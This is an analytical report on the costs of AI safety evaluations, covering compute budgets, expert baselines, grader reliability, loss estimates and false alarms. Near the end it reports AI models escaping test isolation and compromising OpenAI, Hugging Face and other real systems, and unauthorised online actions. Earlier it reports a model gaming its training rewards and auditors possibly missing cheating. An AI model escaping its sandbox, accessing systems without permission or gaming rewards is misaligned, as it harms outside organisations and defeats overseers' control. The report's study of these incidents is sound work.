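In a post on measuring agents' abilities, METR describes an agent's score as a function, s(x), of the resources it uses, where x can be money, tokens or time. Most evaluations report only one point on this curve, the score at whatever budget the evaluators chose. One point is enough if the curve has flattened by then, but if it is still rising, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Readers can't tell whether the curve has flattened unless the evaluators report the budget and, ideally, the scores at smaller budgets.

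On AISI's hacking exercises, each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. The curve is then approximately

s(x) = a + b × log₂(x)

where b is the gain from each doubling. Every further gain of b points costs as much as everything spent up to then. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that this is easy to miss, because developers often plot costs on a logarithmic axis, where a straight line looks like steady progress but conceals exponentially rising costs.

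AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. A 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. If experts had agreed to treat the model as dangerous at a 10% success rate, the threshold from Gekker and colleagues' example, it would pass a test with a budget of 2 million tokens and fail one with 4 million, so two careful evaluators could reach opposite verdicts.

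AISI and Irregular suggest choosing a budget by looking at the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It starts high, when the budget is too small for the model to finish anything, falls as successes appear, and rises again when extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that would fail anyway. AISI recommends finding the lowest point to avoid overspending.

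The lowest point is a good guide to how much compute an attack would take, but it can be a poor budget for a safety test. In the example above, if every attempt used its full budget, a success would take 40 million tokens at the smaller budget and about 167 million at the larger one. An evaluator who chose the smaller budget would report a 5% success rate, even though an attacker willing to use the larger one would succeed 30% of the time. The right budget therefore depends on whom the evaluators are worried about. A small budget is enough to show what ordinary users can do, but testing for a well-funded group takes a large one.

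Expenditure curves also let evaluators compare agents with people. METR defines an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the largest budget at which it does at least as well as a person given the same money. Below that budget, an attacker would get more from the agent than from hiring a person. METR thinks agents typically do better on small budgets and people on large ones, though this could change.

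Evaluators can measure the curve from a single long run by reading off the scores at smaller budgets, which takes less compute than running the test again at each budget. But an agent told it has a week may plan differently from one told it has a day, so the two methods can give different scores.

### How much larger budgets change the results

Since 2025, AISI has tested how much models gain from compute budgets much larger than usual. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reports the following average gains across six models.

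| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (software) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

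The gains vary widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. Still, the usual budget was clearly too small for some benchmarks and adequate for others. AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program or trying an attack.

The same post reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks. This differs from the table because the post measures the gain from 1 million to 10 million tokens, while the table starts from the top of the range that evaluators already use. Most of the gain on these benchmarks comes before that point. This is consistent with METR's 2025 description of giving models enough tokens for their success rates to level off. AISI also cites METR results suggesting that gains at very high budgets may not extend to all software tasks.

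On hacking exercises, by contrast, all ten models that AISI tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. Models needed a budget above 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of the exercises. AISI estimates that the attack in The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

Longer tasks generally need more tokens. For 289 hacking and software tasks, AISI compared how long each takes a skilled person with the fewest tokens any model needed to solve it. It says a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions. These figures seem inconsistent with the curve AISI fitted to the data, in which tokens rise no faster than human time. If an hour-long task takes a few million tokens, that curve implies that a 40-hour week's work should take tens or hundreds of millions. The compute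 needed to test week-long tasks is therefore uncertain by a factor of ten or more. In one extreme case, a recent model used up to a billion tokens on MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch.

A small token budget also makes progress look slower, because models run out of tokens on long tasks first. AISI measures progress in hacking by the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with an 80% success rate. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task in AISI's suite takes 12 hours. For models released over the past year, the trend in task length was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

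AISI kept the smaller budget because, without it, the newest models solved so many of the tasks that AISI could no longer calculate the task length at which they began to fail. A low cap can keep an old test useful for comparing models a little longer, but the scores no longer show the most that the models can do.

Researchers disagree about whether newer models gain more from each extra token. AISI finds that they do, especially on hard tasks. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, finds no consistent trend in the gain per token, although the largest budget that models can use productively has grown. On either view, a budget that was more than enough for last year's models may be too small for this year's.

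The way tokens are divided among attempts also affects the result. AISI compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that together used the same number of tokens, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, the share of questions solved rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, where each attempt needs a long chain of work, it rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%. Ten attempts are useful to an attacker who can tell which one worked, as a hacker usually can, but less useful to someone following instructions for making a toxin, who may have no easy way to check them. A complete report of a result would therefore include the token budget, the number of attempts and the feedback the model received.

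A larger compute budget can be well worth the money. AISI's suite of hacking exercises has 71 tasks, so five attempts at each, at $10 a run, would cost about $3,550 per model. In the earlier release example, each additional percentage point of sensitivity was worth $390,000, so the extra compute would pay for itself many times over if it let the test catch even a slightly larger share of dangerous models. But a larger budget also raises the scores of safe models. If evaluators keep a threshold chosen for a smaller budget, they may raise more false alarms, and each percentage point of lost specificity in that example costs $490,000. They should therefore choose the budget and the threshold together.

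### Why capabilities get cheaper while evaluations get dearer

The cost of compute is changing quickly, in two directions at once. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, collected the prices of running three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. They fitted the equation

log(price of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

where the logit is a transformation that stretches out scores near 0% and 100%. The coefficient β₂ shows how the price changes over time for models with the same score. Among models that offered the best value when they came out, the price fell by a factor of about 5 a year on a set of graduate-level science questions and about 12 on competition mathematics. On software tasks the estimate was also about 5, but with so little data that the true change could be anywhere from a rise of nearly 50% a year to a 32-fold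 fall.

Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. The trends are compatible because the best models keep using more compute. If the price of a token falls tenfold but the next improvement takes a hundred times as many tokens, the bill rises tenfold. Gundlach and colleagues had only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark, so the exact rate is very uncertain. If it held, a $40,000 programme of tests on the best models would cost between $120,000 and $720,000 a year later.

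In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier (2025) argues for evaluating AI abilities while they are still expensive, rather than waiting until the same results are cheap to obtain. He estimates that thorough and timely evaluation may cost millions of dollars a year. Without it, he says, people will struggle to foresee the effects of abilities that are expensive today but that everyone will soon be able to afford.

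The amount of warning is easy to calculate. If a task costs X today and its price falls by a factor of g each year, it will cost Y after

ln(X/Y) / ln(g) years

Suppose a model can carry out a harmful task with $1,000 of compute, and defenders are most worried about the many people who could spend only $10. If the price falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, those people will be able to afford the task in two to three years. An evaluator who tests now pays 100 times as much as one who waits until then, but gives defenders two to three years to repair software or strengthen safeguards beforehand.

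The warning could be much shorter. Cottier estimates that the price falls by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, and at 900 the task would cost $10 after about eight months. Gundlach and colleagues think their lower estimates are more realistic because they count the extra tokens that reasoning models use, cover a later period and include far more models. However, they also found that the price of achieving the highest scores on the science questions fell by a factor of 31 a year, compared with only 1.7 for the lowest scores. The price of new abilities may therefore fall faster than the average.

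This argument for testing early has limits. Nobody has shown that the price of a cyberattack falls at the same rate as the price of answering science questions. An early warning is also worth nothing if defenders would act the same way without it. Evaluators need not run every test at the highest budget if they can predict the results from cheaper runs, which AISI is trying to learn to do. An expensive test is easiest to justify when a model is close to a dangerous threshold and defences take years to build.

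### What price to put on compute

Evaluators usually count compute at list price, the amount a developer charges its customers. This is the right figure for an outside evaluator's budget if the evaluator pays that price, but often it doesn't. OpenAI gave Kapoor and colleagues credits to test its models, so the $40,000 is the value of the compute at list prices and is probably more than they spent. Access can also limit outside evaluators more than price does. Anthropic's default spending limit was $5,000 a month even for its highest tier of customers, and larger tests needed special approval.

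A developer testing its own model doesn't pay list price. Its accountants might count the internal cost of chips, buildings and electricity, but a decision about testing should consider what else the chips could be doing, since they cost the same whatever they run. If they would otherwise sit idle, the test costs little more than the electricity. If customers are waiting, it costs the revenue the developer turns away, which is close to the list price. If the test displaces research, it costs whatever that research was worth to the developer. A developer that could have rented the chips to customers but used them for research presumably values the research at least as highly as the revenue.

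Some developers seem to be short of compute. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites a filing in which Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it can direct to research, customers or internal use, and says that demand has historically exceeded capacity. When compute is scarce, the right price is its opportunity cost, which is probably at least as high as the list price. Anthropic also warns in the filing that some of its leased equipment could turn out to be unsuitable for its needs, and an evaluation run on that equipment would cost much less.

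The choice of price also affects comparisons between evaluators. When a developer gives METR free access, the cost of compute doesn't appear in METR's accounts. An analyst who asks whether the test was worthwhile for society should still count that cost to the developer, at the same rate as for a test the developer runs itself.

Developers do not appear to publish what share of their compute goes to evaluation. Gan reports that, according to one developer's accounts for 2026, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, but that figure covers research and training as well as testing. For his model, he assumes that safety research takes 5% of compute in normal conditions, a figure taken from a scenario rather than a measurement.

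Hugging Face puts the cost of training a leading model at $50 million to $100 million. The whole agent leaderboard cost less than 0.1% of that, and eight repeats would have cost between 0.3% and 0.6%. A developer that repeated the tests throughout training would spend more. For small models, evaluation can cost more than training. One research group saved 154 versions of each of 16 language models during training, and testing all 2,464 could exceed the training cost.

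## How to count expert time

Experts write an evaluation's tasks, set its human baseline, red-team the model, grade its answers and interpret the results. Their time often costs more than the compute, and evaluators can't always buy more of it at short notice. Some of these jobs are fixed costs, which all the models tested share:

expert cost per model = (tasks + baseline + training of graders) ÷ number of models + red-teaming + grading + interpretation

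| Job | Work for the first model | Work for each later model |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tasks | All of it | Replacing tasks that have leaked or become too easy |
| Human baseline | All of it | None, unless the tasks or the permitted tools change |
| Red-teaming | All of it | Nearly all of it, since each model has its own weaknesses |
| Grading | Guidance, training and marking | Marking, or checking a sample of an automatic grader's marks |
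| Interpretation | All of it | Nearly all of it, since each model fails in its own way |

*Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour*, the mental-health evaluation mentioned earlier, values its 218 hours of human work at $10,528, about 21 times the $500 spent on calls to commercial models. Three specialists spent 40 hours writing a scoring manual and agreeing on how to apply it, which cost $2,500. Training the reviewers took 15 hours and cost $1,500. The reviewers, graduate students in clinical psychology, then spent 163 hours scoring responses, at about $40 an hour.

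The manual and training are fixed costs as long as the same reviewers stay. Based on the average for the five models scored, adding another would take about 33 hours and cost about $1,300. This would be only a partial check, because the reviewers scored 4,100 of the models' 42,230 responses. Scoring all of them at the same pace would have taken about 1,700 hours and cost $67,000. The project also trained a seventh reviewer but excluded that person's scores because they matched the specialists' only 69.5% of the time, and agreement fell after training. A realistic budget therefore includes training a few people whose scores can't be used.

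### What a human baseline costs: TasteVal

For harder tasks, the human baseline can be the largest expense. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models design experiments and draw conclusions from them. Developers track this kind of ability in their safety frameworks because AI systems that can do research could speed up the development of more dangerous ones.

TasteVal has eight unpublished tasks from AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. In an example task that Jaffe and Sherburn published but didn't use, the participant picks 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages, so that a small model trained on them predicts text as well as possible. The participant, a person or an AI model, describes the experiments, and a separate coding agent runs them on a single processor and reports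 the results. Every participant gets the same coding agent. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of processor time and last up to 120 hours.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each one to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field before starting. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

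An expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, including salary at $119 an hour. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, about 1/32 as much. The experts worked for a median of 67 hours, which comes to about $8,000 in salary, so salary accounts for most of the difference.

The comparison gives people and models the same processor time but very different amounts of money. Jaffe and Sherburn think this may understate what the models can do, because an agent with $9,123 to spend might perform much better. They have some evidence that spending more helps. When they made an earlier model, Opus 5.0, think for longer between experiments, the total cost rose by 53% and the model became an estimated 1.38 times as efficient. But the confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped, and nobody has tested a 32-fold increase.

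The ratio of 32 is also specific to this setup. In preliminary experiments, a small change that let the software reuse text the model had recently read cut the tested model's own token costs to about a fifth without affecting its performance. The human result was the best of about three attempts per task, which is harder to beat than a single attempt, so an evaluator who could afford only one expert per task would probably have found the model further ahead.

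At the average price, the 24 expert attempts cost about $219,000. Opus 5.5's six attempts at each of seven tasks cost about $11,800 (it refused the eighth task). The expert baseline can be reused, so spread over the 20 models in the study, it adds about $11,000 per model, roughly the cost of testing Opus 5.5. If the study had covered only two models, the baseline would have added about $110,000 per model.

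Writing the tasks took an average of 30 hours each, or 240 hours in all, while the expert attempts took roughly 1,600 hours. An evaluator who budgets only for writing the tasks would miss most of the human work in a project like this.

### METR's baselines and their critics

Kwa, West and colleagues needed many more baselines for METR's study of AI progress, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They estimated each model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. They measured how long the tasks take people using more than 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. These baselines covered 148 of the 169 tasks, and the researchers estimated the length of the other 21 themselves.

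METR's employees did the shortest tasks, which take less than a minute. For the rest, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They had about five years' experience on average, and most had attended highly ranked universities. METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating and paid bonuses for completing a task and for finishing faster than others.

These bonuses meant that someone who was stuck could earn more by guessing or giving up and moving on to another task. On HCAST, the largest set of tasks, about 460 attempts produced only 286 usable times. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that counting only successful attempts makes long tasks look shorter than they are, and therefore makes models look less capable. When they calculated the contractors' time horizon the same way as the models', it was only about an hour and a half, although METR paid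 contractors for up to eight hours per task. They attribute this largely to the payment scheme.

A contributor who wrote one of the tasks raised further objections in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*. Nobody had completed that task under METR's baseline conditions, so METR's estimate of its length relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited. Both earned more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor says they were honest but is uneasy about the incentive. METR's data also listed the easy version at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

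These are good reasons to distrust the estimate for any single task, but they barely weaken the study's main finding. The trend hardly changed when the contributor repeated the analysis without the estimated tasks. Errors in the baseline matter more when an evaluator wants to know whether one model has crossed a threshold, because they don't cancel out as easily as in a comparison across many models.

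One of the study's authors replied that METR had already spent more than $150,000 on baselines and had made only as many tasks as it needed for acceptable error bars. That is roughly $60 per hour in the study, though some of the money may have paid for attempts the study didn't use. The author also pointed out that error bars shrink with the square root of the number of tasks. Halving them would therefore take four times as many tasks and at least $600,000 in baselines.

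A baseline also depends on how well the experts know the system. On five real problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The models' results were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. Evaluators who are worried about insiders, such as the power-station employees in the earlier example, need baselines from people who already know the system. Those people need fewer hours, but they are scarce and have other work.

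### Red-teaming hours

Published figures for expert red-teaming are scarce. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) gives one of the more detailed accounts, describing a two-day exercise on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Participants worked on plans for six hours on the first day. On the second day, one group spent four hours revisiting its plans with access to an AI model. The exercise produced 6,829 conversations with the model, containing 27,766 prompts and responses. Organisers reviewed the plans, ran a further quality check on those that passed, and sent them to specialists for evaluation.

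A participant who attended both days contributed ten hours. For every 100 such people, the total is 1,000 hours, or $119,000 at the TasteVal rate, before anyone has evaluated a plan. Reading all the conversations at three minutes each would take about 340 more hours. The organisers also had to write scenarios and supervise the sessions.

The expert time that red-teaming takes also depends on what it finds. The British institute's team broke the safeguards on a new OpenAI chatbot in about six hours. If the safeguards had held, the team would have had to decide how much longer to keep trying, and the less effort it made, the less convincing the result would have been. Evaluators who plan for the time a typical successful attack takes will therefore run out of hours on the safest models, where a finding that the safeguards held needs the most evidence.

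### Why the wage understates the cost

The calculations so far use an expert's wage as the cost of their time. This is reasonable when evaluators can hire another person with the same skills, but some tests need a virologist who also understands language models, or a nuclear engineer with security clearance. If every such person is already busy, their time should be priced at its opportunity cost, as with scarce compute. The work they give up may well be another evaluation.

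Suppose a specialist has 200 hours available this year. Evaluation A would take all 200 and is worth $1 million after its other costs. The specialist could instead do four smaller evaluations, each taking 50 hours and worth $400,000. At $119 an hour, the specialist's time on A would be recorded as costing only $23,800. But choosing A means giving up $1.6 million worth of other evaluations, so it is the wrong choice. When expert time is the main constraint, evaluators should rank projects by value per expert hour, which is $5,000 for A and $8,000 for the smaller evaluations.

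Offering higher pay helps one evaluator, but if it only draws a specialist away from another, the total amount of testing doesn't increase. Higher pay may persuade more people to train for the work in the long run, but not in the weeks before a release.

A survey supports the idea that money isn't the only constraint. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, asked 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics what had held back their studies with human participants, on a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact). Lack of time came first with an average of 2.6, followed by lack of funding at 2.3 and difficulty finding participants at 1.8. The gap between the ratings for time and funding is small, and the survey covered all kinds of human studies, not just safety evaluations. Most respondents came from academia, so companies may face different limits.

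Bo and colleagues also interviewed 17 researchers, whose accounts show how these problems make each other worse. Health researchers found it hard to reach medical specialists and patients. Another researcher had to recruit participants again after scammers applied for a study that required very specific qualifications. Waiting for ethics approval interrupted projects, and some companies and nonprofits had no formal ethics review. One researcher pointed out that developers update their models so often that it isn't always possible to test them with people.

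Funding can still determine whether a study happens. One interviewee lost a major grant and abandoned a neuroscience study of how people interact with AI, which would have cost an estimated $300,000. Another put the cost of purely computational research at less than $1,000 per paper. An evaluator on a fixed budget will therefore be tempted to choose a computational test even when only a study with people would inform the decision.

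### Replacing experts with models

The high cost of experts is a strong argument for giving some of their work, such as writing evaluation tasks, to AI models. *SecProbe* (2026), an evaluation of how coding agents deal with security flaws, used models to write its tasks at about $0.64 each, while 30 hours of work on a TasteVal task would cost $3,570 at the experts' rate. The tasks are very different, and the $0.64 covers only the models that wrote them, not the time of anyone who checks them. At that price, writing 353 tasks would cost about $226, a small expense compared with the roughly $5,000 it would cost to run nine models on them once in each of two scaffolds.

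Model graders are similarly cheap. *StealthBench* (2026), which tests whether hacking agents can avoid detection, uses a panel of three models to grade every run. The panel adds about 18% to the cost of a run. All 771 runs cost $345 including grading, so grading cost about 7 cents a run.

How much money this saves depends on how much checking experts still do. In the earlier example, a question set produces 1,500 answers per model. If an expert needs five minutes to mark each one, marking them all takes 125 hours and costs about $14,900 at $119 an hour. If experts mark only 50 answers, as experts at the British institute typically do for each new system, the marking takes about four hours and costs about $500. Experts still have to write the guidance and interpret the results.

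Even if experts agree with the model's grades on all 50 answers in a sample, the model's true error rate could be as high as about 6% (at 95% confidence), or roughly 90 wrong grades out of 1,500. Jaffe and Sherburn compared one of their automatic monitors, which screens proposed experiments for rule violations, with their own judgement in 30 cases. It matched every time, which is consistent with an error rate of up to about 10%. Statistical methods can combine expert and model grades to get a more precise estimate from the same sample, but experts still have to grade that sample.

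Human graders make mistakes too, so an automatic grader doesn't have to be perfect to replace them. In the mental-health evaluation, the six trained reviewers whose scores were kept agreed with the specialists 78.8% of the time. An automatic grader that matched this rate would be a reasonable substitute for the reviewers, provided its mistakes were no more harmful than theirs.

That condition is hard to meet when the grader is similar to the model under test. Two models trained on much the same data may make the same factual errors, so a grader can accept a wrong answer because it would have given the same one. Experts have misconceptions too, but there is less reason to expect their misconceptions to match the model's errors. Adding graders helps little if they all share the error.

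The direction of the mistake depends on what the test is for. On a test of dangerous knowledge, a grader that accepts wrong answers makes the model look more capable than it is, which can cause a false alarm. On a test for misconduct, a blind spot shared by the grader and the tested model has the opposite effect, because bad behaviour that neither model classes as bad goes unreported.

TasteVal shows how this problem can arise. Jaffe and Sherburn used an auditor based on Opus 5.5 to look for cheating in every run, including Opus 5.5's own. It flagged none of the final submissions from four leading models, one of which was Opus 5.5. People checked every submission it flagged, which corrects false alarms but doesn't reveal cheating it missed. The clean result may well be accurate, since Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks and instructions to discourage cheating. To estimate how much the auditor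 missed, experts would have to read a random sample of the runs it cleared.

They would have to take a fresh sample for each new model, because a grader that is reliable on one model's answers may share more errors with the next model. Using a grader from a different developer should reduce the shared errors, but not eliminate them if both developers train on similar data.

Results close to the threshold should also get more expert checking. Suppose experts agreed in advance to treat a model as dangerous if it scores at least 50%. If an automatic grader with a 6% error rate gives one model 80%, its errors can't change the verdict. If it gives another model 48%, a few dozen wrong grades could. An evaluator with only 20 expert hours left should spend them on the second model.

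## What missed dangers, false alarms and testing accidents cost

The release example assumed a loss of $2 billion from releasing a dangerous model and $50 million from holding a model back. In practice, analysts have to estimate both losses and add any harm from the testing itself.

### Building a loss estimate

The estimate for a missed danger starts from a specific scenario, because "a biological attack" is too vague to price. The analyst then multiplies three numbers:

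loss from a missed danger = extra chance of the harm × size of the harm × share that detection would have prevented

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) shows how to estimate the first two from a test result. Righetti considers an epidemic started by one person or a very small group. He supposes tests have found that an AI system enables another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. His model combines the number of people with the relevant training, the share who could succeed, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attempt starts an epidemic (about 20%) and the deaths that would follow (about 2.5 million).

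With the AI system, the number of people who could make such a virus rises from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises less steeply, from 0.15% to about 1%, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to try. His central estimate of deaths rises from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. At $8.75 million per death, the additional 12,000 deaths come to about $100 billion a year, before any safeguards. Eleven reviewers gave broadly similar but somewhat lower estimates.

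A capability test informs only part of this calculation, because no test of a model measures how many people want to start an epidemic. In Righetti's simulations, raising the graduates' success rate to 10% alone leaves deaths below 10,000 a year. If one graduate in a million also became willing to try each year, deaths would exceed 100,000.

Righetti's central estimates are medians, but calculating an expected loss requires the average. The average is much higher here because his 90% range for yearly deaths runs from 1,200 to 305,000, and the worst outcomes pull the average up. If the simulated results follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the average is about four times the median. Using the median in the decision formula would therefore undervalue the test.

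However, detection would prevent only part of the loss, which lowers the estimated value of the test. Suppose the developer responds to a warning by adding safeguards that stop half of the misuse, but six months later someone else releases an equally capable model without safeguards. Detection then prevents half of the loss for half a year, or $25 billion of the $100 billion. Analysts who count the full $100 billion credit the test with preventing harm that would have happened anyway.

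### The value of a statistical life

Righetti's $8.75 million is a value of a statistical life, which governments use to compare the cost of a safety rule with the deaths it prevents. The EPA, the American environmental regulator, gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay $100 to reduce their risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. That reduction would prevent one death among them on average, so the value of a statistical life is the $10 million they would pay in total. The figure is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

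The US Department of Health and Human Services updates its figures for the value of a statistical life every year. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives a central value of $14.1 million for 2026, with low and high estimates of $6.6 million and $21.5 million. The range comes from a review of published studies, adjusted for inflation and income growth since 2013. The US Department of Transportation currently uses $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012 (*Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis*, 2021). Kearsley also gives a central value of $726,000 for a year of life in full health, at a 3% discount rate. That figure suits a test for harmful medical advice, which may cause illness rather than death.

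Righetti's figure of 12,000 deaths a year implies an annual cost of about $169 billion at the 2026 central value of a life, and $79 billion to $258 billion across the official range of values. The highest value is about three times the lowest, while the top of his range for deaths is about 250 times the bottom. The number of deaths is therefore a much larger source of uncertainty than the value of a life.

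These values are also American, and they rise with income, so an analyst who applies them to deaths worldwide has to decide whether to count a death in a poorer country for less. Many people would find doing so unacceptable. Using a single value for everyone avoids the problem but no longer reflects what people would pay.

Refusing to put a dollar value on lives has its own risk. In January 2026, the EPA announced that it would stop putting a dollar value on certain health effects of ozone and fine particles, citing uncertainty in the estimates, according to The Regulatory Review's *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026). When dollar costs are compared with dollar benefits, leaving those harms out in effect counts them as zero.

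### What reducing catastrophic risk is worth

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, applied the same values to the possibility that AI kills everyone. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from a simple calculation. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American output per head. His model then asks how much of that sum a society should spend, given that spending removes only part of the risk. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

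s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is a multiple of yearly consumption. With deliberately low inputs of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk and 180 for the value of life, their product is 1.8%, so a society should spend a little under 2% of its income on reducing the risk.

Jones's main estimate is much higher. He assumes that the risk of extinction over ten years is 1%, that spending could remove up to half of it, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, even if future generations count for nothing. If only a fifth of the risk is removable, the figure falls to 5.9%. If a future population as large as today's also counts, it rises to 29.5%.

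Because these inputs are guesses, Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and was at least 1% in about 65% of runs and zero in about 33%. Stanford GSB (2026) quotes him as unsure of the right number but certain it is far above current spending, and puts 1% of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion using a different method. It calculates how much consumption a planner would give up to make the benefits of advanced AI certain. Even if the chance of doom is only 1%, it finds, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever. This resembles the value of a perfect test because it measures what removing the risk entirely would be worth, whether or not anyone knows how to do that.

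Both results depend on treating extinction as the sum of individual deaths. The underlying values come from small risks that people accept in ordinary life, such as those of a dangerous job, and nobody knows whether they hold for the loss of everyone at once. Jones's model also depends on how far a given sum reduces the risk from AI, which no one has measured. His simulations treat nearly every possibility, from useless to highly effective, as equally likely. His estimate covers all ways of reducing the risk, so it supports a much larger total budget for safety but doesn't show what share should go to evaluations.

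### What a false alarm costs

A false alarm leads a developer to delay a safe model, restrict it or add safeguards it doesn't need. Suppose that each week a new model would be worth $60 million more to its users than the old one, bring in $40 million more in revenue and cost $15 million more to serve. Each week of delay then costs the developer $25 million in profit and the users $20 million in value beyond what they would have paid. A three-week delay therefore costs society $135 million, of which the developer bears $75 million.

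This total can change considerably depending on whether customers switch to another model during the delay and whether later models are delayed too. If customers switch to a rival's equally good model, the developer still loses its profit, but the rival gains most of it and users lose little, so the cost to society is much smaller than the developer's loss. If a successor will replace the model after six months regardless of the delay, a three-week delay removes about 12% of the model's time on sale. If the successor is also delayed by three weeks, the delay carries over to every later model.

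Developers have recently disclosed several delays, though these followed real problems rather than false alarms. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview in February because the model had begun to game its rewards. In April the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for repair. The post gives no cost for either decision. If training cost $50 million to $100 million, as Hugging Face estimates for a leading model, and took 100 days, three days of it would be worth $1.5 million to $3 million, and a false alarm that led to the same decision would have wasted as much.

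Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), argues that a pause should last as long as a developer needs to meet a reasonable safety standard, rather than for a fixed period. On that view, the cost of a false alarm depends on how quickly the developer can show that it was false. A cheap follow-up test that showed this in three days instead of three weeks would save society about $115 million in the example above.

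Unnecessary safeguards cost less per day than a delay but can last for the life of the model. Suppose a model receives a million requests about computer security each day, of which 1,000 are malicious. A filter that stops 90% of the malicious requests and lets through 99% of the legitimate ones blocks 900 malicious requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones. If each wrongly blocked request wastes ten minutes, users lose about 1,670 hours a day. Kearsley values paid time at twice the wage, to cover benefits and overheads, or about $49 an hour at the American median. At that rate, the filter costs users about $30 million a year, and more if they are highly paid specialists or give up on useful work.

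Developers can reduce this cost by giving vetted users a version with weaker safeguards, as Anthropic does for some partners who work on cyber defence. But they then have to trust those users to keep the model under control.

Frequent false alarms also make people less careful with true alarms. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, which left the tasks in use for longer. These dismissed warnings count as missed dangers, although earlier false alarms may have led reviewers to dismiss them.

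### Accidents during testing

Tests of hacking ability can do damage, because evaluators often switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it can do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models in internal cybersecurity tests got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

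OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. It reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests run in an outside company's environment, which had internet access by mistake. Anthropic reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed. The office of US Representative Casar noted in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident went undetected for about three months. Separately, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test that deliberately gave it internet access.

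The companies' accounts show four kinds of cost:

- Outside organisations had to find and repair damage from tests they had not agreed to take part in.
- Investigators had to reconstruct what the models did. OpenAI (2026) brought in the security firm CrowdStrike, as well as METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's account ran to 37 pages, while METR and Redwood produced 91 pages on a single week of events.
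- Engineers had to rebuild the test environments. Anthropic moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation and built software to detect and stop escape attempts.
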